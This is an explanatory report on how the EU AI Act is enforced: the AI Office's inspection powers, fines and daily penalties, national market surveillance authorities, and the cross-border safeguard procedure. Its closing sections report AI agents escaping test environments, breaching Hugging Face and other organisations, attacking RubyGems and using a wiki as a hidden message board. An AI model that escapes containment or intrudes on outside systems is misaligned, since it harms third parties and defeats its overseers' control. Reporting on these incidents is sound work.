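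Suppose a company that signed the code promises to test its models for hacking skills before release and then skips the test. The Commission cannot fine the company for breaking the code alone. It would have to prove a breach of the Act, such as a failure to evaluate a model with systemic risk, and the broken promise would be useful evidence. Signatories do benefit, because the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

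### Which AI systems does the office supervise?

National authorities supervise most AI systems. Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for two groups:

- systems that use a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model;
- systems that form all or part of a very large online platform or search engine, a category in the Digital Services Act for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

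The AI Office's powers were only recently extended to corporate groups. The 2024 text did not make these powers exclusive, and it covered only cases in which the same provider had developed both the model and the system. If one subsidiary trained a model and another sold a chatbot based on it, the group could argue that they were different providers. The current text refers to providers in the same "undertaking", a term from competition law for companies that act as one economic unit.

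The regulation justifies the first group by the AI Office's existing responsibility for models, and the second by the reach of large platforms and the Commission's role in supervising them under the Digital Services Act. The case for a single supervisor is fairly strong when one company makes both the model and the system built on it. An investigator trying to find out why a chatbot gives dangerous advice may need to examine its filters, its instructions and the model itself, all of which that company holds.

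The AI Office supervises the providers of these systems. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group.

This produces an odd result when a social network adds a chatbot from an unrelated company. The AI Office supervises the chatbot company, because its system is part of a very large platform. The network is only a deployer and belongs to a different group, so on a literal reading a national authority enforces the network's own duties under the AI Act. The Commission would still supervise the network under the Digital Services Act.

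Article 75 makes four exceptions, which leave the following systems with national authorities:

- systems related to products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, lifts and toys;
- safety systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supplies;
- systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide, as far as they fall under Article 74(6);
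- systems for the administration of justice.

According to the recitals, national authorities should keep control mainly where specialised supervision already exists. These exceptions apply only when the same company or group developed the model and the system, and they do not cover systems in very large platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees systems that EU institutions and agencies provide or use.

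The AI Office is also responsible for any outside assessment that a high-risk system in its remit needs before reaching the market. It must give this work to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to check products, and the provider pays for it. After the launch, the provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the provider's member state.

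### From a letter to a locked door

For systems within its remit, the AI Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority, and Article 75a adds detailed rules on how it may use them. It can use many of these powers before it opens a formal investigation, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

The AI Office can ask for information in a simple letter or in a formal decision. A company may ignore the letter, but if it replies, it must not mislead the AI Office. A decision obliges the company to answer fully, and the company can challenge it in court. The AI Office sends a copy of either to the authority in the member state where the company or its legal representative is based.

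The office can ask for documents and for the data that a provider used to develop a high-risk system. It can obtain the system's source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and only after tests based on the data and documents have failed to settle the matter. It can also order a company to explain how a system works and to keep evidence that the company might otherwise delete.

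Article 75a also allows inspections, remotely or on site. The AI Office must inform the national authority before it begins. On site, its officials may:

- enter business premises, land or property;
- examine and copy records in any form;
- question staff and record their answers;
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires.

Seals are useful when an inspection lasts more than a day. Officials who find a cabinet of test reports late in the afternoon can seal the room overnight, and a broken seal in the morning would show that someone had been inside.

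If someone obstructs the officials, the national authority must help them, with the police if necessary. Like Euratom's inspectors, the officials cannot use force themselves. The AI Office needs a judge's permission only where national law requires it, and it applies to a national court, whereas in Euratom cases the Commission applies to the President of the Court of Justice.

That court checks that the proposed use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, and it may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach and how serious the breach would be. It cannot demand the office's case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the inspection decision is lawful. EU competition law divides review between the courts in much the same way. The national judge must act "promptly" but has no fixed deadline like the three days in the Euratom Treaty.

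The right of entry covers only premises in the EU. If an American developer has a sales office in Dublin but its researchers and computers are in California, officials can enter only the sales office. To investigate the work in California, they depend on remote access, orders to produce information, and the threat of penalties. Euratom's inspectors rarely have this difficulty because the nuclear material they check is in the member states.

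The AI Office can ask a national authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf. It can also appoint outside experts to help, as well as national officials whose employers agree. If an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist.

### Commitments and penalties

If a company under investigation offers to change its behaviour, the AI Office can make the offer binding under Article 75b and end the case without deciding whether the company broke the law. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its promise, or the company supplied false or incomplete information.

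If the office finds a breach, it can order the company to correct it within a reasonable time and impose a fine. As in cases about models, it must first send the company its preliminary findings. The maximum fine depends on the type of breach and is the higher of a fixed amount and a percentage of the company's worldwide annual turnover. For smaller firms, it is the lower of the two.

| Breach involving an AI system | Maximum fine |
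|---|---|
| Using or selling a prohibited type of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most other rules, a decision or a binding commitment | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

A false answer can therefore cost more when it concerns a model, because Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% for it.

A company might prefer a single fine to compliance. Article 75c therefore adds periodic penalties, which accumulate until the company complies. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company with an annual worldwide turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, could owe €5 million a day for keeping inspectors out. After 219 days, the total would equal the maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover.

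The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, with the names of the companies and any penalties. It may recover the full cost of its work on a breach from the company responsible. Fines go into the EU budget.

The Commission has drafted separate procedural rules for these cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the October 2026 draft lists six investigative steps, each of which would restart the five-year time limit, up to ten years in total. Companies would see the file only through outside advisers. Both provisions closely follow the rules for models.

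### Do the inspection powers reach models?

The consolidated text of the AI Act indicates that the AI Office's powers under Article 75a do not extend to general-purpose AI models. Article 75a covers the tasks given to the Office by Article 75(1), which lists only AI systems. The inspection clause refers to tasks "under this Section", and the powers over models are in a different section. The July 2026 amendments did not change the provisions on models in Articles 88 to 94 and 101.

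| Power | Model | AI system under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Yes |
| Test the product | Yes, with access up to an employee's level | Yes |
| See the source code | Yes, for an evaluation | For high-risk systems, if other checks have failed |
| Enter and seal premises | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Withdraw the product | Yes | Yes |
| Impose periodic penalties | No clear power | Yes |

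It is unclear whether the Commission can impose periodic penalties on model providers. Article 101 mentions them in its rules on setting the amount, and the implementing regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits. But the sentence that gives the Commission its power to penalise model providers mentions only fines.

The Commission would stretch the rules on evaluations if it relied on them to enter a provider's buildings. They allow access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, but they concern technical access for testing, and a provider could reasonably expect a right of entry to be stated as plainly as it is in Article 75a.

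The difference probably comes from how the two sets of powers developed. Market surveillance authorities could already inspect the premises of companies that make toys or machines. According to the recitals, the AI Office needed the same powers when it took over supervision of certain AI systems from them. No national authority had supervised general-purpose models before, so there were no inspection powers to transfer.

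For some purposes, an evaluation is more useful than a visit. A tester with access to a model's weights can learn much more about whether it can write malicious code than an official who walks round the provider's office. But an evaluation examines only the model that the provider makes available, and the provider knows it is coming. Officials on site might find evidence that an evaluation does not reveal, such as an email telling staff to leave out a bad test result, or a second model that nobody has mentioned.

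The gap is widest for a developer that sells only access to its model. If the developer also runs a chatbot, the AI Office can inspect its premises over a suspected breach involving the chatbot. The Office may use what it finds "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which includes the rules on models, so a document from a chatbot inspection could be used in a case about the model. But the officials must state the subject of the inspection, and a court might reject the evidence if the chatbot was only a pretext.

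### What happens before release?

The Act largely exempts research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they reach the market or enter service. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, such as a university's model for studying proteins. A company that also sold such a model could not rely on this second exemption.

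The exemption for work before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A developer can test a diagnostic tool on old patient records in its laboratory without coming under the Act. Once the developer asks a hospital to try the tool on current patients, the exemption no longer applies. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when an AI agent escapes from a laboratory test and reaches real websites. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may help to settle this.

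The exemption means that most supervision of models comes after they go on the market. The Commission can then ask how a developer trained and tested a model, but it has no general right to observe the training. Euratom's inspectors, by contrast, see the design of a new plant before any nuclear material arrives. If an international agreement limited the size of training runs, a check after release could show that a developer had exceeded the limit, but it would come too late to stop the run. It would also miss any model that the developer never released.

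One duty can arise earlier. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or after the provider learns that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they could know this before training starts. The Commission then learns that a powerful model exists or is coming, but its officials gain no right to enter the data centre.

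### One model in four products

Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model and uses it in its own chatbot. A bank builds a credit-scoring tool on the same model, and a manufacturer uses it in a medical device that reads X-rays. A national border agency builds a tool on it to estimate how likely travellers are to overstay. The AI Office supervises the model, but the four products have different supervisors.

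| Product | Who supervises it? | What if the model's developer had built it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's chatbot | AI Office | It did |
| Bank's credit-scoring tool | National financial supervisor | AI Office for the developer, financial supervisor for the bank |
| Medical device | National authority for medical devices | The same national authority |
| Border agency's tool | National data protection authority or a similarly independent body | AI Office for the developer, national authority for the agency |

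The chatbot is the simplest case, because the same company made the model and the system.

The bank is the provider of its credit-scoring tool and does not belong to the developer's group. Under Article 74(6), the national authority that supervises the bank's financial services also supervises AI tools directly connected with those services, such as credit scoring, unless the member state has chosen another authority. A tool for hiring the bank's cashiers would normally go to a different authority. Even if the bank had also trained the model, the exception for financial institutions would keep the credit-scoring tool under national supervision.

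The exception covers only systems that financial institutions provide, so it does not apply if the bank buys a finished tool from the model's developer. In that case, the AI Office would check whether the developer had designed the tool properly, and the financial supervisor would check how the bank used it. If applicants from one region kept receiving low scores, the two authorities might first have to work out whether the problem was the tool's design or the bank's use of the tool.

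Medical devices have their own EU safety law, so the authority that already checks them also checks the AI inside, whoever built it. This avoids having two authorities examine the same device. It also means that a developer can move supervision of its AI system from the AI Office to a national authority by building its model into a medical device, although the AI Office keeps its powers over the model.

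The border agency's tool falls under Article 74(8), which requires member states to assign supervision of such systems to their data protection authority or to another body that meets the same conditions. If the agency were Frontex, the EU's own border agency, the European Data Protection Supervisor would supervise the tool instead.

The law is less clear if a border agency trains both the model and the tool. The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but Article 74(6) deals only with financial institutions. Read literally, the exception would never cover a border agency, and the AI Office would supervise its tool. The legislators presumably meant to refer to Article 74(8) as well, since they otherwise had no reason to mention police and border authorities. A court might correct the mistake by looking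 at the purpose of the exception, but an agency that wanted to avoid supervision by the AI Office would be safer with an amendment.

The detailed duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They begin on 2 December 2027 for the credit-scoring and border tools, and on 2 August 2028 for the medical device.

Suppose the shared model tends to misread names from certain countries, so the bank's tool confuses applicants' records and the border tool flags the wrong travellers. The financial supervisor might see the errors in loan decisions but be unable to get information about the model from the developer. Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office, which must supply within 30 days whatever information it considers relevant.

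Correcting the model could be harder. The AI Office can order changes to it if the developer has broken its own duties or if the fault creates a systemic risk. Misreading names might not meet either condition. In that case, the national authorities could require the bank and the border agency to fix their tools or stop using them, but the developer could keep supplying the same model to other customers.

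## What do national authorities do about high-risk systems?

Most high-risk AI systems will go on sale before any public official has examined them. The AI Act borrows this approach from EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys and lifts. Manufacturers check their own products against the legal requirements or pay a specialist to do so, and inspectors look for faults in products on the market. Officials could not approve every toy in advance, but a dangerous one is often easy to recognise by handling it. A faulty AI system can be harder to spot because the fault may appear only when someone compares thousands of decisions.

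### Checks before sale

Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Before the first sale, they carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check against these requirements. They then sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods.

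The provider of a hiring tool does the whole assessment itself. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), biometric uses, such as recognising faces or emotions, are currently the only ones on the Act's high-risk list that can require an outside check. Even the provider of a biometric system can avoid that check by following official standards in full.

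AI in a regulated product is checked under the rules for that product. If the law on lifts requires an independent body to examine a lift, that body also examines the AI in the lift's safety system.

The outside assessors are called notified bodies and are usually private testing organisations. Each state needs a notifying authority to approve and monitor them. Marcelin points out that this authority does not assess AI systems itself. A notified body must be independent of the provider. Notified bodies that already check products such as medical devices may also check the AI in those products for now, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by late January 2028.

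A provider may also conclude that its system is not high-risk, even though its use is on the list. Article 6(3) allows this for minor tasks, such as converting CVs into a standard format. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. If the CV tool in fact ranks applicants, Article 80 lets the national authority reclassify it and order the provider to comply. A provider that misclassified the tool to escape the requirements also risks a fine.

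### Powers after sale

Market surveillance authorities take over once a system is on the market. A state may have several, but one must be the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other states. Anyone who believes a firm has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, whether or not the breach affected them.

Most of the authorities' powers come from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product inspections. Under Article 14, they can:

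- demand documents, technical data and details of the supply chain;
- enter and inspect business premises without warning;
- obtain samples under a false identity and take them apart;
- order a firm to correct, withdraw or recall a product, and ban the product if the firm does not comply;
- impose penalties.

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 74* adds powers suited to software. Authorities can have full access to the data a provider used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, and can see its source code under the same conditions as the AI Office. They can also carry out inspections and obtain samples remotely.

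Remote sampling could work well for a hiring tool. Suppose an official opens an account in the name of an invented company and uploads 400 pairs of CVs. The CVs in each pair are identical except that one applicant is 32 and the other is 58. The tool scores both equally in 160 pairs, prefers the younger applicant in 150 and prefers the older one in 90. If age made no difference, the 240 unequal pairs would split about evenly, with a standard deviation of:

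√240 ÷ 2 ≈ 7.7

The younger applicant won 150 pairs, 30 more than expected. That difference is nearly four standard deviations, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The official would have this evidence before the provider knew anyone was investigating.

National law determines whether an authority can use its powers alone or must first go to court. It also sets the penalties, within the AI Act's maximum fines. Besides naming an authority, each state therefore needs a law that lays down penalties and gives the authority its powers, as Kroet (2025) explained for Euronews.

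If a type of high-risk system presents a serious risk in two or more member states, national authorities or the Commission can propose a joint investigation, which the AI Office helps to coordinate.

### One faulty hiring tool in three countries

Suppose a Lithuanian firm starts selling the hiring tool in Finland, Austria and Lithuania in spring 2028, when the high-risk duties will apply to it. The tool uses another company's model, so national authorities supervise it. After a rejected applicant complains, the Finnish authority runs the CV test and finds that the tool marks down older applicants.

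The procedure combines the European Commission's *Article 79*, Article 81 and the right to a hearing in Regulation 2019/1020. The dates below assume that the firm refuses to correct the tool and that every step takes the maximum time allowed.

| Step | Time limit | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Finland presents its findings to the firm | None | 4 September 2028 |
| Finland orders a correction | After at least 10 working days for the firm to reply, unless the case is urgent | 18 September 2028 |
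| The firm's time to correct the tool ends | At most 15 working days | 9 October 2028 |
| Finland bans the tool on its own market and notifies the Commission and other states | "Without undue delay" | 10 October 2028 |
| Other states and the Commission can object | 3 months from the notification | Until 10 January 2029 |
| If anyone objects, the Commission decides | 6 months from the notification | By 10 April 2029 |

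The Finnish authority must evaluate the tool once it has sufficient reason to think the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Age discrimination concerns a fundamental right, so the authority must also inform and cooperate with the national bodies that protect such rights. Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation, so an authority could take a year over it without breaking any of the limits in the table.

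When Finland orders the correction, it must also tell the Commission and the other member states what it found, because the firm sells the tool abroad. The firm must then correct the tool everywhere in the EU. If it does so by 9 October, applicants in Vienna and Vilnius benefit from the Finnish test, and the Austrian and Lithuanian authorities have very little to do.

If the firm refuses, Finland can ban the tool only in Finland. Employers in Austria and Lithuania can keep using it unless their own authorities act. If nobody objects within three months, the law treats the Finnish ban as justified, and the other states must take suitable measures of their own, such as withdrawing the tool.

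Suppose instead that the Lithuanian authority objects because it thinks the test CVs were unrealistic. The Commission then consults Finland and the firm. If it finds the ban justified, all member states must restrict the tool; otherwise, Finland must lift the ban. The Commission has six months from Finland's notification to decide, so an objection on the last possible day leaves it only three.

The time limits are much shorter for a prohibited practice, at 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision. Under Article 82, an authority can also act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk.

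Under the safeguard procedure, national authorities investigate and the Commission makes the final decision on a disputed ban. The procedure therefore depends on a national authority opening a case. If the Finnish authority never examined the tool, the Commission would have no national measure to review.

The procedure also needs an authority in the receiving country. If Austria still had none in 2029, it would be unclear who could make Austrian employers stop using the tool.

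### How many states have named their authorities?

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate both kinds of authority. Three months earlier, Kroet found that in at least half of them it was still unclear which authority would supervise firms. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most were still behind schedule a week before the deadline.

The most recent full count is from 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that maintains a guide to the Act.

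| Position in June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities designated (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One designated, or plans announced (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither designated (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

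Of the five most populous states (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland), only Italy had both authorities. Some states have probably made progress since the count. Poland's lower house of parliament, for example, had passed its bill six days before it.

The eight contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026 do not match the nine states in the first row. An April copy of the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still named eight, and marked those of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting a final national decision. The list included Latvia, although the Institute counted its plans as incomplete. It omitted Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, although the Institute reported that all four had designated their authorities. The Commission examines each state's notification before it publishes a contact point, which may explain some of the gaps.

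Denmark's status is unclear in both counts. The Institute cites a law, in force since August 2025, that designated three Danish market surveillance authorities. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August 2026 that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and that people had nowhere to complain. This may be because the 2025 law does not cover all the duties that began in August 2026. If so, the figure of nine slightly overstates how many states are ready.

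States did much better at naming the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen, and all 27 have done so. This was probably easier because those bodies already existed, and their main new power under the Act is to obtain documents through the market surveillance authority.

### Are there really 2,000 authorities?

The law firm CMS gives a far larger number in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, stating that the member states met their obligation to notify their authorities and that the published list contains about 2,000 of them.

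That list appears to cover authorities that already inspect ordinary products rather than bodies that states have chosen for the AI Act. The examples in CMS's article include the Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. The article's 38 product categories include cosmetics, tobacco and crystal glass.

CMS is right about the authorities for regulated products, which under Article 74 normally also check the AI in those products. A state may therefore already have AI supervisors for lifts, even if it has never heard from its lift inspectors about AI. But since July 2026 this rule has covered only eleven product laws, on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices, so it does not make every inspectorate on the list an AI authority. The rule also does not cover hiring tools, which belong to no product category. A state has to choose an authority for those tools, and the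 June count measures that choice.

### What happens to states that are late?

The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a state that has not named its authorities. It does not appear to have done so under the AI Act.

The Commission has acted over a similar failure under the EU's deforestation law, which required states to name authorities by 30 December 2023. According to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026), it sent formal letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to name all the required authorities. Bulgaria had named them for every product under the law except rubber. The four governments have two months to reply.

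Those letters came almost three years after the deadline. With the same delay, the first letters about AI authorities would go out in mid-2028, about six months after the duties for hiring tools begin. Bulgaria and Greece would probably receive them, because neither had designated an AI authority by June 2026.

### Three national designs

The Act lets each state decide how to organise supervision, as long as its authorities are independent and impartial and have enough resources. Spain, Cyprus and Ireland have made very different choices.

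Spain created a new agency for AI in 2023. According to CMS, a draft law would have the agency enforce most of the Act's bans and the transparency rules. It would also supervise high-risk systems in five fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, and essential services such as credit. Other authorities would keep responsibility for areas such as policing and the courts. The agency can concentrate on AI, but it also has to learn about schools, employers and power grids. Despite its early start, Spain had still not formally designated a notifying authority by June 2026.

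Cyprus made its communications regulator the notifying authority, the market surveillance authority and the single point of contact, so firms and complainants deal with only one office. About ten states have given a communications regulator the leading or coordinating role, or expect to, judging by the Future of Life Institute's descriptions. In Germany, a draft law would give that role to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates energy and railways. These regulators are used to dealing with large technology companies, but most have little experience of hiring or medicine.

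Ireland divided the work among 15 existing bodies, each of which can look at AI within a field it already supervises. But a firm or complainant must first find the right body, and a product that serves several fields may fall under more than one. The government planned to add a National AI Office by August 2026 to coordinate these bodies and replace a minister as the point of contact. The Netherlands has proposed a similar network of ten authorities.

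*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found in 2025 that early plans had a single authority in each state approve notified bodies, while many authorities shared market surveillance. Some of the final laws split the approval role too. Finland and Ireland each named four notifying authorities, and Slovenia named five.

Hungary's market surveillance authority is the Minister for Enterprise Development. The Act requires authorities to act without bias, but a minister responsible for helping businesses grow may find it awkward to order one of them to withdraw its main product.

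### Why is there so little to judge?

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the first duties had been due to begin.

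According to the recitals, the main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards and guidance providers need were late and that national authorities had not been set up on time. Without standards, a provider would have had to work out for itself how accurate a hiring tool must be, with no authority to ask.

Concern about competitiveness may also have contributed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that such fears had slowed the Act's implementation. A government that worries about burdening its own AI firms has little reason to hurry, and the late states have faced no obvious consequences so far. But national governments had little to do with the delay in the standards, so the EU might have postponed the duties even if all 27 states had been ready.

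National authorities already have some work, because the Act's bans have applied since February 2025. For example, an authority could take action against an employer that uses AI to infer its workers' emotions without a medical or safety reason. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have also covered AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*. Authorities can therefore use the procedure against banned systems, and against systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk. But a Finnish official who ran the CV test today could not use the high-risk requirements to order a correction to the tool. The applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as those against age discrimination at work.

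Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the Omnibus recitals, lawfully selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type. A firm that sold its hiring tool to one employer in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

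Providers update software often, so many exemptions may be short. But the provider and the authority could disagree about whether an update was significant, and at first each national authority would have to decide this for itself. So even in 2028 there may be too few cases to judge how well national supervision works.

### The case for national supervision

The simplest argument for national enforcement is that national officials know the local language. A hiring tool may treat applicants fairly in English but misread CVs in Finnish, and an official who works in Finnish is more likely to notice. Knowledge of local life also helps. A gap of several months in a young Finnish man's CV often means military service, so a tool that penalised such gaps would put many men at a disadvantage. Translators hired by the AI Office would not necessarily know to test for such problems.

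CMS bases its argument on sector knowledge. Banks use AI throughout their work, so a financial supervisor that ignored it could no longer supervise them properly. Similarly, an inspector of medical devices has to judge whether a software error could harm a patient.

Another advantage is that national courts already hear disputes about dismissals, loans and discrimination, and can review an authority's orders in the language and legal system that a small firm knows. The rejected applicant in Finland could also sue the employer at home, and the authority's findings might help prove the claim.

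States also have inspectors in place. The list behind CMS's figure of 2,000 is a poor count of AI authorities, but it shows how many offices already check products across the EU, from northern Finland to Madeira. The Commission could not easily match that presence, which is needed when someone has to inspect a product on site, such as a lift whose AI keeps opening the doors between floors.

The arguments for national enforcement are strongest for regulated products and for organisations that use AI, because both are in a particular place. They are weaker for a provider that sells the same software online in 27 countries, because its data and source code are the same everywhere and 27 separate examinations would mostly repeat one another. Article 79 is meant to avoid this repetition by letting one state's findings take effect in the others, but this makes the whole EU dependent on the authority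 that investigates first.

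## Which arrangement acts faster?

Central enforcement is not reliably faster than national enforcement. Euratom's inspectors have the quickest legal procedure for entering a building. But Italy's data protection regulator took one of the quickest actions against an AI product in Europe when it stopped ChatGPT from using Italians' data in 2023, ten days after a leak. Both central and national authorities have often taken two years or more to reach final decisions in large digital cases.

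### When a firm refuses to open the door

The table compares what happens after a firm turns inspectors away under Euratom and, for an AI system that the AI Office supervises, under Article 75a of the AI Act.

| Step after the refusal | Euratom | AI Act, Article 75a |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission asks a judge for an order | No deadline | No deadline, and necessary only where national law requires it |
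| The judge rules | 3 days | "Promptly", with no fixed limit |
| The Commission goes ahead if delay is dangerous | At once, with approval afterwards | Depends on national law |
| National authorities get the inspectors in | No deadline | No deadline |
| The Commission penalises the firm | No deadline, and no fines | No deadline, but fines and daily penalties |
| The Commission decides on the suspected breach | No deadline | No deadline |
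| The firm appeals to the Court of Justice | Suspends the sanction | Suspends the decision only if the Court orders it |

The three-day limit for the Euratom court order is the only one in the table counted in days. If the Commission applied on Monday afternoon, the inspectors would have a ruling by Thursday and could enter with police help soon afterwards. In an emergency, they could enter on Monday evening.

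Under the AI Act, the wait depends on whether national law requires a judge's approval. If it does not, the police could open the door the same day, which is faster than the ordinary Euratom route. A busy court might take weeks to give approval. EU competition law lets the Commission apply for permission before an inspection, as a precaution. If national courts allowed the AI Office to do the same, much of the difference would disappear.

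A delay of a few days matters more for software than for uranium, because an employee can delete a folder of test results in seconds, while moving several tonnes of uranium drums takes a lorry and leaves a gap in the accounts.

Inspectors who enter a company's premises may still not get its records quickly. Commission officials inspected the online retailer Temu in Ireland from 2 to 5 December 2025 under the EU's law on foreign subsidies. They reached the premises within a day, but the Commission was still arguing about the files months later. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that Temu failed to supply several of the records and documents that officials requested during the inspection.

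For general-purpose models, the AI Office has no right of entry, so neither a judge nor the police can help it get information faster, and its remedy is a fine. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can follow an unanswered request for information with a second one before it fines the company. An earlier case under the Digital Services Act suggests how long that can take. According to the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024), the Commission asked Microsoft about the risks of AI features in its Bing search engine on 14 March 2024, then sent a binding request on 17 May with a deadline of 27 May. That deadline fell 74 days after the first request.

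### The first case under the AI Act

The first case about AI models began before the Commission could enforce the rules on them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They had compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI also informed the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

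The duties on model providers already applied, but as Tech Policy Press noted, the Commission could not yet investigate or impose fines.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI agents attack RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the Hugging Face breach and the three other intrusions |
| 2 August | The Commission's powers over model providers begin |
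| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 1 September | The Commission confirms that more than 30 companies have received requests |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has reported another incident, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board |
| 11 September | Researchers publish the RubyGems attack, and a Commission spokesman says the EU could recall models |
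| By 9 October | The Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the attacks |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that the Commission is investigating both companies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January |

The requests almost certainly went out in two rounds, which is why reports differ on whether they were sent in August or October. Mätzler dates the first round to 24 August, and Euractiv's report of 26 August supports this by placing the requests in the same week. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the same day that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), which explains why some accounts use that date.

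OpenAI and Anthropic were probably not the main targets of the first round of requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that most went to firms that were not yet talking informally to the AI Office. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

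The Commission questioned both companies about the attacks later, most likely in the first nine days of October. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from them, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to that month. The Commission asked for more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

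Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents before October, but the office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Cornelißen records that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also testing one advanced model from each company. The EU therefore had some access to documents and models within weeks, largely because the companies cooperated. The AI Office took about two months from the start of its powers to demand answers about the attacks themselves.

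A binding decision is much further away. By 4 December, 124 days after the powers began, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. On 6 December, Stanciuc still described the investigations as in preparation.

The RubyGems attack happened in May but became public only in September, which shows another delay that no enforcement power can remove. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the incident report the Act required. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. An authority that depends on such reports cannot act until the company sends one or someone else discovers the incident.

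### Can the Commission act on an accident in testing?

The companies' best defence may be the exemption for research and testing before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had not settled how far the AI Office can use its powers against an unreleased model. The AI Act is a product law, so many of its duties depend on whether a company has placed something on the market, but a model that has never been on sale can still break out of a laboratory and damage a real company.

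The Commission reads the duties more broadly. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission listed loss of control and cyber offence among those risks two days before its powers began. On this reading, the breach of Hugging Face could be evidence that OpenAI had failed to assess what its model might do, even if the test was research.

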